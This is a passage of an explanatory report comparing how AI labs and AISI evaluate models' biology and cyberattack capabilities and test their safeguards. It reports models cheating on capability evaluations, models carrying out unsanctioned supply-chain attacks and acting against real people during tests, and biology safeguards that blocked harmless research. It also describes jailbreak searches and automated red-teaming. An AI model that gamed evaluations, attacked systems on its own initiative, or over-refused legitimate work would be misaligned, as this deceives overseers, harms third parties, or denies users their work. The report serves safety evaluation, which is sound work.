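Developers increasingly stopped making the argument for weaker attackers. The change had already begun when Stein-Perlman wrote. In May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the danger. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with the main reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats even the smallest and cheapest of the three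 new models as "High" and argues that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could misuse the model to "build dangerous bioweapons", and says that Anthropic therefore blocks or limits the model's performance in biology. In most of Anthropic's applications, questions that the biology safeguards flag go to Opus 5, a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos.

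This largely answers Stein-Perlman's criticism for novices, because a developer that assumes the ability no longer has to explain away a high score. The criticism still applies to CB-2, where Anthropic still claims that its models fall short. Anthropic does name the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, which is more than Stein-Perlman found in 2025. As a precaution, it also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, even though it judged that neither Mythos model crossed CB-2.

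The new approach can hinder legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August, after the safeguards had stopped too much harmless work. It continued to block requests in dual-use areas such as virology and toxicology. Before this change, a biologist's ordinary question might have been blocked because of a threshold that nobody was sure the model had crossed.

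Developers therefore also have to test the safeguards, and both designs are useful for this. OpenAI ran a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity on GPT-6 Astra, much as a coverage team would. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any of the training data. In a separate test closer to emulation, automated attackers changed their approach in response to the model's answers. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker was able to make. Neither test included the filters that protect the commercial product.

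Outside testers can find gaps in these layers before release. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test. Earlier OpenAI models tested under the same conditions had refused all of them. With the filters on, no requests got through. But an attacker might find a way past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off.

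## Where do the labs' cyberattack evaluations fall between the two?

Cybersecurity evaluators, unlike those in biology, can let a model attempt the dangerous task, because they can have it attack a copy of the software in an isolated lab. Based partly on such tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before.

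### What "Critical" requires

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits of every level of severity, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

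The condition about whole attacks requires adversary emulation, since only a complete attack could show that a model meets it. The condition about exploits requires something between the two designs. It concerns one part of an attack, as an item on a coverage list would, but the model has to break many real, protected products, so a proxy task isn't enough. Neither condition includes the attacker's skill or budget, because the human contributes almost nothing.

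### From a perfect score to real targets

The first benchmark OpenAI cites is ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. It earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running arbitrary code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

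OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on these was 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, had a success rate of 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, solved none.

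The gap between 100% and 31.5% isn't a reliable measure of memorisation, because the newer flaws may be harder and ExploitBench gives partial credit. But the lower figure is a better guide to how Astra would do on a flaw it had never seen. While working on the new set, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These discoveries are more relevant to the threshold than either score, because the threshold is about unknown flaws and both benchmarks supply known ones.

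OpenAI then ran tests that matched the threshold's wording more closely. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They told it to find unknown flaws and compromise each target. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

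Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI also had Irregular test Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

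Irregular's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it is relevant to whether Astra can break "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI's experts showed that Astra could break two hardened systems, and Irregular added successes on less protected ones. It is reasonable to conclude that Astra could break many hardened systems, but this is an extrapolation.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

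OpenAI found that Astra has an ability, and successes are enough to support that finding even if OpenAI's methods didn't bring out Astra's full ability.

The successes do have to be genuine. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can write an exploit. This kind of cheating can't easily explain Astra's zero-days, because no answer existed for the model to find.

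Earlier cyber ratings depended on claims that models lacked certain abilities. In July, OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models "High", the level below Critical, which implied that they met neither of the conditions for Critical. OpenAI made the same claim about GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in September, based on its automated tests. GPT-6 Sol did about as well on these as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. OpenAI reported no expert-led attempts on real targets for either GPT-6 model. It therefore published weaker evidence for these High ratings than for its Critical rating, even though showing that a model lacks an ability takes more evidence than showing that it has one.

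Unequal token budgets also complicate the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws that a model must turn into working exploits, OpenAI reports a top score of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol used far more tokens to reach its top score, and GPT-6 Sol did better at similar budgets. GPT-6 Sol's lower top score may therefore reflect less computing rather than less ability, and an attacker could pay for more computing. GPT-6 Sol's score of 5.5% on the recent flaws is better evidence that it falls well short of Astra.

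### Anthropic's four tests

On the day OpenAI announced its finding, Anthropic published cyber results for Claude Mythos 5.1. All four tests ran without safeguards.

| Test | What the model starts with | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in V8 and its patch | Complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | An entry point into open-source software, with no clues about particular flaws | Some progress in 78.7% of attempts, top grade on 17 targets |
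| Firefox 147 | 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the browser | Complete exploits in 245 of 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | More exploits than Mythos 5 |

Mythos 5.1 is very good at turning a known flaw into an exploit, but it is less reliable when it also has to find the flaw. On OSS-Fuzz, it earned the top grade on 17 of about 830 entry points, a success rate of roughly 2%. Mythos 5 earned 13 top grades and Claude Opus 5 earned 4.

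The ExploitBench results look much worse than Astra's 100%, but the two companies count differently. OpenAI gives a flaw full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, while Anthropic's 222 is a count of single attempts. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 54% of them. If every attempt had an independent 54% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − 0.46⁵ ≈ 98%.

The true figure is probably lower, because the model may fail every time on the harder flaws. Still, most of the apparent gap could come from the scoring.

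The Firefox score should be read with similar caution. The test runs the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has compromised the engine. Astra's exploit in OpenAI's expert-led test got through the sandbox, so that one success shows more than any of the 245 in the Firefox test. In ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. An independent judge would be better, particularly since AISI found cheating to be so common.

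Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 of its two-tier scale. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive capabilities, and adapts in order to persist. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to Tier 2, but that "we have yet to see novel offensive capability".

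The four tests are not well suited to showing that the model lacks Tier 2 abilities. Three of them supply the starting flaw or crash, and none requires the model to run an operation, so a model with Tier 2 abilities would have had few chances to show them. Anthropic has reduced the harm that a mistaken conclusion could cause by blocking potentially harmful cyber uses in Fable 5.1, the public version of the model.

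The two companies' ratings also can't be used to rank their models. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and writing exploits is enough to meet one of them. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires complete operations, new capabilities and persistence together. A model that wrote superb exploits but could not run an attack might therefore be Critical at OpenAI and Tier 1 at Anthropic. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already released a successor model and found it even better at discovering vulnerabilities.

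### Whole networks

An attacker who wants a company's customer records has to do much more than write an exploit. AISI tests the other steps with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end.

One of AISI's earlier ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any passwords. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI described both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a way in.

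The newest range, Zero Energy, is much more demanding. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a security-reviewed design and no planted route for an attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

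Twelve successes in a row allow a strong claim. The formula for clean tests works in reverse here, and gives a 95% lower limit on the success rate of

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

This limit applies to the network as AISI set it up. Thesis9 notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching, so the success rate against a defended company could be far lower.

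A success is more convincing without a planted route, because the model found a path that the designers hadn't meant to leave. But if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. Those failures also give some independent support to OpenAI's July judgement that Sol was below Critical.

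The low cost matters for attackers who don't care which company they rob. At $50 an attempt, trying 300 companies would cost $15,000. An ordinary criminal would first need an equally capable model without safeguards, and OpenAI does not offer one to the public. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

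### Stealth, defenders and campaigns

Most of these tests reward a model for getting in but don't penalize it for setting off alarms. In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for triggering alerts. The exploit benchmarks have no defender. A model that scans every machine on a real network may reach the database quickly, but the company may notice and disconnect it within minutes.

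There is some evidence that, because of this omission, results from undefended networks overstate what models could do to a well-guarded one. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a set of 22 separate skill tests. It averaged 100% success in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100% in simulated network attacks, and only 52% in evasion, the skill that most other tests leave out. The sample is small, however, and a 52% success rate in evasion is still a concern.

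Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework is the best designed of the developers' methods for noticing gaps in coverage, and it had already shown that evaluators were neglecting evasion. But a good score on separate stages would not show whether Gemini 4, or any other model, could complete all of them in order while someone tried to stop it.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to adversary emulation because it uses long scenarios based on real incidents. Astra solved nine of the ten tasks at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. For an attacker who gets only one try before the defenders react, the average success rate is a better guide than the number of tasks solved at least once.

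Nobody has published a test of the largest attacks that developers worry about. OpenAI's threat model for Astra has three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI says it considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations in each scenario. Its published tests show that Astra could supply important parts of such a campaign, but they don't measure whether anyone could sustain one for months, choose targets well or profit from it.

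### Old attacks and new attackers

When developers test their safeguards, coverage and emulation catch different problems. OpenAI's coverage test runs a fixed set of hostile prompts without the product's filters. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in this test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so Sol's low score was expected and the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

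OpenAI also reran jailbreaks (methods for getting around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods. None of the known cyber jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, it found some that got help with developing exploits, and it then added defences against them. A team that had only rerun the old jailbreaks would have reported no qualifying exploits and missed these weaknesses.

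One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours just to run the model under attack. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' private rules, which ordinary users can't see. Four outside companies had less access but could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

This access partly makes up for the lack of a helpful-only model, because testers can learn from each failure much faster than a criminal could. A failed attack by these testers is stronger evidence about an attacker who sees only a refusal than about one who has years to search or has stolen a trusted customer's account.

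OpenAI offers vetted defenders looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI includes stolen identities in its threat model, so testers who want to emulate a determined attacker should start from Daybreak Blue access as well as from an ordinary account.

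Anthropic uses both designs too. As a coverage check, it ran its classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) on examples from every category of cyber harm it wants to block. The classifiers scored at the top of the scale, and they also flagged requests consistently across all of its capability tests. In most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That follows for requests that resemble the tests, but it may not for the different ones an attacker would try to write.

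Anthropic therefore also built an automated attacker, which can call the protected model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal. Each task has a concrete goal, such as carrying out a ransomware attack in an isolated environment, and software checks whether the attacker reached it. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

Outside testers also played the attacker. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It got a working exploit in four sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the crucial parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable had added little. This is plausible, but a trial with the weaker model alone would have settled it. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts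 and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to only two of 200 questions, both on dual-use subjects.

### When nobody asked for an attack

GPT-6 Astra's safeguards also have to stop the model from attacking systems on its own initiative. Astra never attacked the decoy in OpenAI's decoy-target test, which was encouraging, but the test resembled a single past incident. AISI simulated a different situation in September and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack compromises software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

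The two results are compatible, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Tests that give a model realistic targets and freedom to act show the most about what it would do, but they are also the most dangerous if the isolation fails.

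### Placing the labs

OpenAI's evaluations fall near the middle. Its benchmarks divide hacking into separate skills, as a coverage team would, and it replaces them as models reach the top scores. It has already retired the puzzles and the benchmark it once used to assess the High threshold. Its expert-led tests were closer to emulation because they used real products and let the model choose its own route, although the model had no victim's network to cross and no defender to avoid.

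Anthropic's four published tests of Mythos 5.1's abilities are closer to coverage in form, because they score separate tasks, but they are far from exhaustive. They all involve finding and exploiting software flaws, and none covers phishing, stolen passwords or moving through a network. Anthropic had earlier tested Mythos Preview by having it hunt for zero-days and build exploits for them. In May, Anthropic said such tests are good for showcasing what a model can do, but that it would ideally have benchmarks that measure this precisely. It adopted ExploitBench and ExploitGym once they became available, which made its models easier to compare but its tests less like an attack. Its safeguard testing is much closer to emulation, because the attackers have a goal and adapt to what the model does.

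Google DeepMind's framework is the closest of the three to exhaustive coverage, because it uses its records of real attackers to choose separate stages to test.

AISI's ranges are closer to adversary emulation than anything the three developers have published about these models' abilities, because the model has to complete an attack and can take any route it finds. But the ranges don't emulate a particular attacker. Zero Energy measures what a model can do by itself, without the limits of a criminal's skill or patience, so it can't show how much the model would help a novice or an experienced gang.
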